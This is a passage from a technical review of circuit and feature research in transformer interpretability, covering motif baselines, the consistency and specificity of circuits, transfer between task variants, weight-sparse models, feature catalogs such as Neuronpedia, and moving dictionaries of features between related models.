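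Information in a transformer flows from earlier layers to later ones, so an attribution graph has a fixed order and cannot contain cycles. To see how much order matters, compare two random graphs, each with 30 nodes and an expected 87 edges. Without an order, there are 30 × 29 = 870 possible directed edges, each present with a probability of 0.1. With a fixed order, only 435 are possible, and each has a probability of 0.2. The expected counts are:

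| Pattern | No order | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward loop | 30 × 29 × 28 × 0.1³ ≈ 24 | (30 × 29 × 28 / 6) × 0.2³ ≈ 32 |
| Three-node cycle | (30 × 29 × 28 / 3) × 0.1³ ≈ 8 | 0 |

These figures count every triple that contains the pattern, even if the triple also has other edges. Both graphs have about 32 triangles. Without an order, a quarter of them are cycles and the rest are feed-forward loops, the same 3-to-1 ratio that Itzkovitz and Alon derived for networks shaped by distance. With an order, all of them are feed-forward loops, which is a third more than without one, regardless of the graph's size or density.

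In a fully connected ordered graph, every triple is a feed-forward loop. The components of a transformer are almost this fully connected, because every attention head can read what any head in an earlier layer has written to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 380,160 triples of heads from three different layers, or 78% of all triples of heads, and each one is a potential feed-forward loop before training begins. It is therefore more interesting to ask which of these connections become strong.

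A 2026 analysis of 99 attribution graphs shows how easily a baseline can go wrong. It is useful only as an illustration, because its author submitted it to a forum where an automated filter rejected it. The author reports that feed-forward loops were over-represented in all 99 graphs, with an average Z-score of 25.7, and that three-node cycles were under-represented in 98% of them. However, the randomized graphs supposedly kept every edge pointing forward, which would rule out cycles.

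These claims cannot all be true. If every edge points forward, neither the real nor the randomized graphs can contain a cycle. The randomized cycle counts would then have a mean and standard deviation of zero, and the Z-score would be 0/0, which is undefined. Cycles can be under-represented only if some randomized graphs contain them, so the randomization must not have fully preserved the order. That mistake would then account for some unknown share of the excess feed-forward loops.

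A better randomization would swap the targets of two edges only if both new edges still point forward. For example, edges from layer 1 to layer 2 and from layer 3 to layer 4 could not swap targets, because one new edge would run from layer 3 back to layer 2. This restriction may not be enough, because if features in nearby layers connect more often than features in distant layers, closeness will produce triangles, as it did in the toy model of the worm. Pruning also keeps the nodes and edges that contribute most to the output, so the baseline should go through the same pruning.

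An earlier study of motifs in neural networks does not settle the matter. In *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, Zambra, Testolin and Maritan (2019) trained a small network with layers of 31, 20, 10 and 4 units on two artificial datasets and counted four-node and six-node patterns before and after training. The same two four-node patterns stood out with all three methods for setting the starting weights, and they resembled patterns in the signalling networks of cells.

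However, those two patterns were already the most prominent before training, and Zambra and colleagues acknowledged that the layered design might produce them. Before they discarded weak connections, every unit connected to every unit in the next layer, which made 97,170 bi-fans unavoidable. The design also made feed-forward loops impossible, because no edge skipped a layer.

Rewiring cannot provide a baseline for some patterns. Two neighbouring layers form a bipartite graph, in which edges only run between two groups of nodes. According to *Auditing bipartite motif interpretations* (2026), keeping each node's number of edges fixed also fixes the counts of four of the six small patterns in such a graph. For instance, a unit with five outgoing edges always forms ten patterns in which one unit acts on two others, wherever those edges go. The bi-fan's count can still change, so rewiring can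 test it.

More recent studies borrow from neuroscience and look at larger structures. In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin link features of Gemma 3 that tend to be active together. These links have no direction, so they cannot form feed-forward loops. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) take the order of layers into account when they measure how strongly one attention head can write to another. They also sorted the heads of Llama-3.1-8B into communities by their activity. In this model, groups of four heads share the same keys and values, and on average 79.5% of a group's heads fell into one community. When they shuffled the heads within each layer, the average was still 68.5%, so the effect was real but amounted to only 11 percentage points.

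Even if attribution graphs contain more feed-forward loops than chance predicts, the loops would not function as they do in cells. In *E. coli*, the loop delays a response because Y takes time to build up, and this delay filters out brief signals. A transformer runs each layer once per token, and the direct and indirect contributions have both arrived by the time a later feature becomes active, so they add together. The indirect path can strengthen or cancel the direct one, but it cannot delay the response to filter out brief signals.

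### Why ten models are not ten observations

A baseline can show that two models agree more than chance predicts without showing why. Models often learn from the same text and use nearly the same architecture, and some are derived from the same earlier model. If ten such models contain the same circuit, that is weaker evidence that neural networks in general would form it than if ten unrelated models did.

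A standard formula for correlated measurements gives a sense of the loss. If each pair of n models has a correlation of ρ, together they carry about as much information as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models. With ρ = 0.5, ten models count as 1.8, and no number of models can count as more than two. With ρ = 0.1, ten models count as 5.3. These correlations are only illustrative, but the formula shows why adding more similar models soon stops helping.

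Shared training data is the most obvious link between models. The Pythia models were all trained on the Pile, which includes web pages gathered in much the same way as GPT-2's training text. Finding induction in five sizes of Pythia is therefore evidence about the effect of size, but hardly any about the effect of data. Similarly, Bali and colleagues' 50 runs of one model design are good evidence about the effect of random starting weights, but not about whether a head would still appear in a different architecture.

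Two networks can look similar simply because they share an architecture. Li, Han and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the activity of heads that share keys and values had an average correlation magnitude of 0.36, compared with 0.18 for other heads in the same layer. Another model whose heads share keys and values in the same way could show a similar pattern even if it had learned something quite different.

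Ancestry is harder to trace. Developers sometimes start from an existing model's weights and train it further. The new model inherits the old one's circuits and may keep them. In distillation, developers train a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs. The student need not copy the teacher's internal steps, since different algorithms can give the same answers, but two students of one teacher are still not independent. Li, Han and colleagues cite a proposal by Liu and colleagues (2026) to use patterns of internal activity to predict a model's provenance. If this method is reliable, it could help researchers avoid counting closely related models as separate confirmations.

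The best remedy is to vary the suspected causes one at a time. Researchers could change the data while keeping the architecture fixed, then do the reverse. A circuit that appeared in every case would be much stronger evidence for universality than the same number of matches among closely related networks.

Shared causes are less of a problem for an auditor, and may even help. If a new model has the same architecture and much the same training data as the models in a catalog, the auditor has good reason to expect the same circuits. That expectation is much less secure when a developer changes the architecture or the training method, and the auditor may then be overconfident because the entry lists many models.

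## Whether a circuit is stable and distinct enough to be listed

A circuit can beat every random baseline and still make a poor catalog entry. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) measures two other properties that matter for a catalog, consistency and specificity. Consistency is the degree to which the same parts appear in the circuits of different examples of one task. If each example led to a different circuit, there would be no single circuit to list. Specificity is the degree to which removing a task's circuit harms that task more than other tasks. If every task led to the same circuit, the entry would not help to explain any of them.

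### Measuring consistency and specificity

Li and Subramani found a separate circuit, C_i, for each of 1,000 examples of a task. They ranked the model's parts by estimated importance and, in their main results, kept the top 10%. The circuit for the whole task, S_P, contains every part that appears in at least a fraction P of the examples' circuits. Consistency is the average share of an example's circuit that the task circuit covers:

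Reuse@P = (1/n) Σ_i |S_P ∩ C_i| / |C_i|

Suppose four examples have the circuits {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 2} and {1, 4}, where each number stands for an attention head. With P at 50%, the task circuit is {1, 2}. It covers all of two circuits and half of the other two, so reuse is 75%.

For specificity, they ablated whole task circuits. Let D(A, B) be the number of percentage points that task A loses in accuracy when a researcher ablates task B's circuit. The specificity gap is then

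gap(A) = D(A, A) − mean of D(A, B) over all other tasks B

If a model's score on addition drops 80 points when the addition circuit is removed and an average of 78 points when another task's circuit is removed, the 2-point gap would mean that the "addition circuit" has little to do with addition in particular.

The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, name tracking (the Mary and John example), multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and two sets of science exam questions, one easy and one hard. The five models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and had up to 4 billion parameters. Removing any large part of a network does some damage, so Li and Subramani also ablated random parts outside each circuit, equal in number and type to the parts in the circuit.

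The circuits were found with two automated methods, EAP-IG and RelP. Both estimate the result of activation patching without patching each part of the model separately. They multiply the change in a part's activation between a clean and a corrupted prompt by the sensitivity of the output to that part. EAP-IG averages the sensitivity over several points between the two prompts, while RelP calculates it once, using linear approximations of the model's nonlinear steps.

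With P at 50%, the results were:

| Parts | Method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap | Extra damage compared with random parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points | 56% of original accuracy |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points | 11% |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 49% |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points | 50% |

Component circuits were therefore consistent but not specific, while the reverse was true of neuron circuits. Mean ablation gave the same pattern as zero ablation, with EAP-IG gaps of 1.6 points for components and 36.1 for neurons.

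The choice of method also greatly affected which circuit was found. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of parts they share divided by the number of distinct parts across both. The EAP-IG and RelP component circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23, whereas the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. A catalog that mixed entries from both methods could list one task's mechanism twice, as if the entries were for different tasks.

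### Why the component circuits look alike

Component circuits overlap partly because they draw on the same small set of MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which only 26 are MLP blocks, but EAP-IG strongly favours these blocks in this model. Circuits for addition examples averaged 24 components, of which 23.7 were MLP blocks. Any two sets of 22 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 18. Ablating such a circuit removes nearly all of the model's MLP computation, so it is unsurprising that performance drops on every task. Too few MLP blocks remain outside the circuit to build a random control with the same mix of components.

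RelP circuits contain more attention heads and overlap less, but most of them were not specific either. The gap was about 13 points in the two Gemma models and close to zero in the other three. However, ablating these circuits did only slightly more damage than ablating random parts, and a circuit that barely matters to its own task cannot be specific to it. The results therefore show that two widely used methods mostly fail to find task-specific components at this setting, but not that models lack such components.

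When Li and Subramani ablated only the components that addition did not share with another task, accuracy fell by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. But for the remaining tasks, ablating the unshared components lowered accuracy on other tasks about as much as on the task itself, or more.

The neuron results are also more encouraging for a catalog than a reuse of 3.9% suggests. Each example's circuit was a tenth of Gemma 2 2B's neurons, or about 24,000, which is very large for one short prompt. If each circuit were a random tenth, practically no neuron would appear in half of 1,000 circuits, but an average of 2,242 neurons did, under 1% of the model's total. Ablating those neurons removed all of the model's accuracy on addition and 55% to 72% of its accuracy on the colour and science questions. Ablating another task's neurons removed 26% to 31% of its accuracy on the same four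 tasks.

Li and Subramani found that sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons in Gemma 2 2B, the only model for which they used autoencoders, although researchers often hope that features will be better units. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, with most of the difference coming from addition. The specificity gap was 28.3% of original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Feature circuits did have the advantage of being about a tenth the size of neuron circuits.

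Name tracking shows that a set of parts can recur consistently across examples and still leave out the mechanism. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across its examples left accuracy at 100%. But when the researchers ablated each example's own top features, the model's probability for the right name collapsed. They concluded that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from one example to the next.

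### What it means for two tasks to share parts

Li and Subramani describe two earlier studies as treating shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm. In 2024, Jack Merullo and colleagues found that 78% of the attention heads in GPT-2 Medium's name-tracking circuit were also used in a task about the colours of objects. In 2025, Philipp Mondorf and colleagues found overlapping circuits for similar ways of editing a string of text, and combined them into circuits for more complex edits.

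The inference needs a comparison with unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani's EAP-IG circuits have an average overlap of 0.56, across pairs that include tasks as different as addition and science questions. If two circuits are the same size, that overlap means each shares about 72% of its parts with the other. This figure is not directly comparable with Merullo and colleagues' 78%, which counts only attention heads and comes from a different model. Still, 78% is much less striking if tasks with little in common can share 72%.

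Two circuits can share a part without sharing an algorithm in at least two ways. The part may do something that every task needs, such as turning tokens into a form that later layers can use. Or it may do different things in different tasks, because a head or MLP block can hold many features in superposition. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites Gabriel Franco and colleagues (2026), who found that the same name-copying head carried different internal signals depending on the sentence template, although its overall role stayed the same.

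Mondorf and colleagues' result is somewhat stronger evidence than overlap alone, because circuits must contain something usable if researchers can combine them to perform a new operation. For most other cases, running one task's circuit on the other task's examples is a more direct test.

### Several mechanisms within one task

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, used this test on GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They kept the top 5% of a model's edges, replaced the activations on the rest with those from a counterfactual prompt, and measured faithfulness:

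f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the right answer's score minus a wrong answer's score, for the circuit C, the full model G and the empty circuit ∅. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model.

The first experiment deliberately mixed two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, a model is given "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must output what box D contains. In Llama, the addition circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, while the entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an even mixture of the two datasets scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, and almost all of its edges were also in at least one of the separate circuits. A single circuit can therefore score well on a whole dataset while containing two mechanisms.

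These results also qualify Li and Subramani's finding about specificity. Ablating a shared MLP block harms many tasks, but keeping only the edges that one task needs is not enough to perform another. Tasks can use the same components but connect them differently, so a catalog should probably record edges as well as heads and blocks.

Rai and colleagues then asked whether one task could hide several mechanisms in the same way. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the number of items or the subject matter. For example, one name-tracking variant had three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others, which gave 136 pairs across the three models:

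| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name tracking | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for naming the first object in a list scored 0.93 on questions about the first object but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. A catalog entry for "entity binding" based on short lists would describe a circuit that mostly fails on long ones.

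The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms. The 86 pairs in which only one circuit transferred are harder to interpret, because one variant's mechanism might contain the other's plus extra steps, or the two might be different mechanisms that partly overlap.

### Different circuits, same computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, published a month later, in June 2026, gives the opposite warning. The five conditions in its copying task differed only in how common the words were. Four used words from different frequency bands, and the fifth, a control, sampled words in proportion to their frequency. The researchers searched for a circuit three times per condition in each of the five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

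Adding the edges found for only one band to those shared by every condition raised accuracy almost equally on all bands. In Pythia-1.4B, the average gain was 75.6 points on the edges' own band and 73.3 points on the others. The circuits had looked specialized because those for rare words were larger in most of the models, and circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the models above 70 million parameters, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

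Even repeated searches within one band gave different circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of a band's edges appeared in all three searches, yet each circuit worked about as well on the prompts from another search as on its own. A likely reason is that the model has several routes for the same information. The search removes edges one at a time, so tiny differences in the data can determine which route remains.

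To check whether the test could detect a real difference, the researchers built a case with two known mechanisms. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorized table after another. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different groups of parts for the two rules. In those models, circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79, and circuits for different rules by 0.21. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other at all.

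The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. On nearly the same task, completing a repeated sequence, both found that circuits transfer. Rai and colleagues found separate mechanisms mainly when they changed the structure of the prompt, which, unlike changing the frequency of the words, may change what the model has to compute.

Transfer is a better way to decide such cases than overlap. In the study by Rai and colleagues, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way, so overlap could not distinguish the two groups. But a one-way failure on its own is weak evidence of a second mechanism. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words got 92.1% of prompts with more common words right, while circuits for more common words got 71.7% of prompts with rarer words right. The researchers attribute this gap to the rare-word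 circuits being larger. Size cannot explain the one-way results of Rai and colleagues, who gave every circuit the same share of edges, but a difference in difficulty might.

In transfer tests, many studies keep every outgoing connection of any part that belongs to the circuit, instead of only the edges that the search selected. For the edges shared by all conditions, this looser method raised measured accuracy by 22 to 85 points. A catalog that used it could easily accept an incomplete circuit.

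Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by which edges seem important for each one, then searching for a circuit in each group. When they tested this, the grouping largely separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. For the other pairs, it was not consistently better than splitting the examples at random. The method could help researchers notice that a task needs two entries, but they would still have to test whether the proposed groups differ.

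### Many perfect explanations of a tiny network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) checked every possible circuit in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Larger networks have too many possible circuits for anyone to check them all.

There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. One is to check that at least one input is true and that not both are. Another is to check for "A but not B" and "B but not A", then accept either. Someone who wants to know how the network computes XOR wants to know which steps it uses and where.

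Méloux and colleagues tested every subnetwork and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each one, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations, and found an average of 536 per subnetwork, or 45,543 in total. They also started with two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons whose activations matched the intermediate steps. Swapping activations between inputs had exactly the predicted effects for 159 of these matches, which included matches for both algorithms.

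As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Choosing the smallest circuit did not settle which explanation to accept, and the researchers saw little reason to reject another just because it used one more node.

XOR is an unusually permissive test because many gate arrangements fit its four possible inputs. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. A language model has to handle vastly more inputs, which should rule out many wrong explanations. But it also has far more parts, and the Pythia results suggest that the problem of multiple valid explanations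 does not disappear with size.

Whether this matters depends on the entry's purpose. Méloux and colleagues point out that researchers may not need a unique explanation if the one they have predicts the network's behaviour and lets them control it. If 85 subnetworks compute the same thing by the same steps, a catalog can treat them as one entry with 85 possible wirings. Two different algorithms that both pass every test are a more serious problem, because they could predict different behaviour on untested inputs.

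### Listing shared parts

Instead of listing a separate circuit for each task, a catalog could list the parts that tasks share, as biologists listed the feed-forward loop rather than a circuit for every sugar. Li and Subramani raise the possibility that models develop reusable parts that support many behaviours, and that this helps them generalize. Induction heads would fit well in such a catalog, since they contribute to both name tracking and copying.

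A catalog entry for a shared part is useful only if someone can say what the part does. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. Three were attention heads. One mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, and the other two attended to whichever tokens mattered for the task. The remaining 14 were MLP blocks, each with 8,192 neurons, and Li and Subramani left the question of what they do for later work. An entry that recorded only that such a block is necessary for all six tasks would be accurate but of little use.

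### Grouping neurons by function

A second response is to group neurons that do the same job. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neuron circuits can be about as small as autoencoder circuits if researchers measure each neuron's activation before the MLP block mixes the neurons together. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons accounted almost perfectly for whether the model chose a singular or plural verb. The researchers selected the neurons on one set of sentences and tested them on another, so this circuit was fairly stable within a narrow task.

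Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example, and their search returned 257 neurons. By hand, they chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found with features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Rescaling the activations of five of the groups changed the model's answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capital of another state. The match between models is encouraging, but it isn't independent evidence, because Arora and colleagues knew the six categories when they chose the neurons.

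This example suggests why individual neurons recur so rarely. A question about Dallas uses Texas neurons and a question about Oakland uses California neurons, so Li and Subramani's measure would count most of that difference as inconsistency. But both questions use the same steps when neurons are considered in groups. Some individual neurons also recur across such questions. Arora and colleagues could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most of their 50 questions by rescaling a single neuron associated with state capitals.

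An entry could therefore describe a group of neurons by its job, such as identifying the state that contains a city, and leave researchers to find the particular neurons in each case. But Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers still need better ways to group and describe them.

### Training models to have separate circuits

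Researchers can also change the model instead of the method. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

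They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of performance, mean-ablating everything outside it. The circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Keeping only the circuit preserved performance on the task, and ablating it severely reduced that performance.

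One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and nine edges:

1. In an early MLP block, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it raises the score of the matching mark.

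The main parts of this circuit have only 41 connections, including the nine in the circuit, which makes it realistic to check what else those parts do. Some of the nodes had the same meaning throughout the training data, but others did not, so even in this circuit a part can serve more than one purpose.

Another circuit decides whether to close one bracket or two at the end of a list. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and takes a high average to mean the list is nested. Gao and colleagues realized that a long list would dilute the average, and the sparse model did make mistakes on long nested lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes. A circuit from a sparse model can therefore suggest a weakness to look for in an ordinary one, even if the ordinary model's wiring is far more tangled.

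Weight-sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They also had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. To study existing models, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. Their results with this approach are preliminary, and the translation could introduce errors.

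## Existing collections and whether their entries carry over to new models

By the end of 2026, researchers had published tens of millions of features and thousands of circuit graphs for open models. A complete catalog entry also needs a test for recognizing the circuit and a list of the models that contain it, and these collections mostly lack both. When a developer releases a new model, researchers therefore have to build a new dictionary of features for it or find a way to transfer earlier findings to it.

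### What the collections hold

The largest collection is Neuronpedia, an open-source website where anyone can look up a feature, read the text that activates it most strongly and test it on new text. In late November 2026, the site listed 43 models, including GPT-2 small, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and its search covered 50 million features and other directions. In June 2026, Neuronpedia used its blog, *The Residual Stream*, to announce a viewer for more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models.

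Each feature page describes one feature of one model. A researcher can roughly test for that feature in another model on the site by running the page's activating text through that model and seeing which features activate. The researcher still has to judge whether any of them is the same feature.

Each attribution graph on Neuronpedia records how features connect, but only for a single prompt. Neuronpedia's *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators* also requires each uploaded graph to belong to one model that is already on the site. The open-source library *circuit-tracer*, announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), computes these graphs and lets users change a feature to see how the output responds. It needs transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for MLP blocks, so someone must train them for a new model before it can be traced.

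Many of the dictionaries come from a few large releases. The biggest is probably *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Some of its dictionaries have a million features. For some settings, it includes several dictionaries that differ only in their random seed, which provide the baseline needed to compare models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) releases a similar suite for three Qwen3 chat models.

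*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes two small projects that come closer to providing the missing parts of an entry. Weightpedia examines single weights in OpenAI's weight-sparse transformer. Its creators want to write a short program that predicts when a given weight matters, which would be an unusually strict recognition test. MechInterp-Replication is a tool for repeating a published experiment on other models. Its first draft replication tested Anthropic's findings about emotion concepts on six open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

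| Collection | Wiring | Function | Recognition test | Models per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia feature pages | No | A short label | Text that activates the feature | One |
| Neuronpedia attribution graphs | For one prompt | Labels on the features | Interventions, if someone runs them | One |
| Gemma Scope 2 | No | No | The dictionary itself | One, plus its chat version |
| Weightpedia | One weight at a time | When the weight matters | A short program, as a goal | One |
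| MechInterp-Replication | Depends on the paper | Depends on the paper | The paper's own experiments | Several |

The MIB benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, uses fixed tasks and models to score methods for locating circuits and variables. A good score is a reason to trust a method, but the benchmark does not describe what the circuits do.

### From one prompt to a general circuit

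Researchers from five organizations published the review *The Circuits Research Landscape* in August 2025. In it, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. For example, a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. To find the general method, researchers usually look for what the model's computations on many related prompts have in common. The review leaves merging graphs automatically to future work.

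Merging might not be enough, because transcoders can break up the geometry of a model's representations. Other researchers had found evidence that language models place numbers on a helix and add them with trigonometry, much as small networks trained on modular addition do. But attribution graphs for the same task contain features that work like entries in a lookup table, each for a particular combination of inputs. A catalog could therefore list addition as a table of sums if it is based on attribution graphs, or as a rotation if it is based on geometry.

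A later analysis of the GPT-2 circuit that completes a range of years also gave a somewhat different picture from the earlier account, which was based on whole components. The company Goodfire traced the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and found many narrow features, including one that responds only when the first year ends in a number close to 11. Its researchers suggested that graphs for many different years could give a more global view.

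The Dallas question comes closest to being an entry confirmed in several models, because researchers keep reusing it. They have traced a version of this prompt in at least four models: Gemma 2 2B, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-1.7B. In Gemma 2 2B, the graph contains the expected step through Texas as well as shortcuts that run straight from Dallas to Austin. But four traces of nearly the same sentence are weak evidence about how models recall state capitals in general.

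### Reusing a dictionary on a modified model

The simplest way to carry a finding over to a new model is to keep the old dictionary. This can work when the new model is a modified version of the old one, because most features keep their directions. McDougall and colleagues made dictionaries for the Gemma 3 chat models by taking those for the base models, which have only learned to predict text, and training them further on conversations. They cite Kissane and colleagues (2024), who found that this usually requires replacing only a small share of the features.

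*DLM-Scope* (2026) tested reuse on Dream-7B, a language model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Without further training, a dictionary from the base model worked almost as well on the chat version as one trained on the chat version itself, except at the deepest layer tested, which instruction training seems to change more.

Pruning, which removes weights to make a model cheaper to run, is another common modification. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied Gemma Scope dictionaries to pruned models and measured how much of the variation in activations they failed to explain:

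| Model | Unpruned | Wanda pruning | Magnitude pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, half the weights removed | 1.1% | 2.4% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 30% of the weights removed | 26.7% | 28.3% | 36.9% |

Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda also considers how strong a signal each weight receives. In Gemma 3 1B, magnitude pruning cut the average number of active features per token from 11.4 to 4.5, probably because many features stopped responding. An auditor who reused the dictionary could wrongly conclude that a concept is absent because its feature no longer responds.

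Low error also doesn't prove that features still mean the same thing, since even the fixed random directions that Korznikov and colleagues tested explained much of the variation. It would be more convincing to check whether each feature still responds to the same text and has the same effect.

### Translating features between sibling models

Two models of different sizes have different numbers of dimensions, so a dictionary cannot simply move from one to the other. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, translate it instead. They worked with pairs from the same family, and the procedure has four steps:

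1. Choose a layer in the small model A, and find the layer of the large model B whose activations correlate with it best. For GPT-2 small and medium, these were layers 6 and 10.
2. Run the same text through both models and save the activations, h_A and h_B.
3. Learn a map in each direction:

h_B ≈ h_A P↑ + b↑ and h_A ≈ h_B P↓ + b↓

Training minimises the error of both maps. It also penalises any change when an activation goes to the other model and back.

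4. Translate the features. An autoencoder has one direction for detecting a feature, w, and another for writing it back into the activations, d. In model B, these become P↓w and dP↑.

To test the maps, the researchers ran the first layers of one model, translated the result and let the other model finish. They measured loss, the average of −ln(probability given to the correct next token), so lower is better:

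| Pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small, then large | Large, then small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe this performance as close to the original. That is fair for GPT-2, where the small-to-large combination does about as well as the small model alone, but too generous for the Gemma pair. There, going from small to large raised the loss by 0.92 compared with the large model alone, so the probability of the correct token typically fell by a factor of about 2.5 (e^0.92 ≈ 2.5).

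The translated dictionaries were better than random ones but clearly worse than dictionaries trained on the large model. In the Gemma pair, they left up to 42% of the variation unexplained, partly because Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions and Gemma 2 9B has 3,584, so a translated dictionary can cover at most 64% of the larger space's dimensions. The translated dictionaries were more useful as starting points for training, which in the Pythia pair reached high accuracy with 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch.

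Single directions often transferred better than whole dictionaries. The researchers transferred steering vectors, which push a model towards some behaviour when added to its activations, to make Gemma answer in a particular European language. The vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few in between, and tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

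The same split appeared among features in the GPT-2 pair. Features for sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, but features for meaning tended to transfer either very well or hardly at all. Maintainers of a catalog might therefore need to check each entry about meaning individually, even within a model family.

Steering vectors have transferred in other families too. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) moved them from the 1B and 3B Llama 3 models to the 8B model, where they usually had much the same effect as the 8B model's own vectors. But these models are not independent, because Meta made the 1B and 3B models by pruning an 8B model and training the pruned models to match the outputs of larger ones.

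### Crosscoders and a misleading penalty

A third approach is to train one dictionary on two models at once. In a crosscoder, each feature has a single activation strength f_j for a given input but a separate direction in each model. For a base model and its chat version, the reconstructions are

ĥ_base = Σ_j f_j d_j,base + b_base and ĥ_chat = Σ_j f_j d_j,chat + b_chat

If a feature's direction in the base model has a length near zero, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model. Researchers first took such features to be concepts that the model had learned during chat training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many of them were products of the training penalty, which for each feature equals

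f_j (‖d_j,base‖ + ‖d_j,chat‖)

This penalty can hide a shared feature in two ways. The first is shrinkage. Suppose a feature contributes c to one model's activation, and the crosscoder estimates that contribution as u. Minimising (c − u)² + λu gives u = c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a contribution of 3 in the chat model becomes 2.5, while a contribution of 0.4 in the base model becomes zero. The feature then looks unique to the chat model although both models have it.

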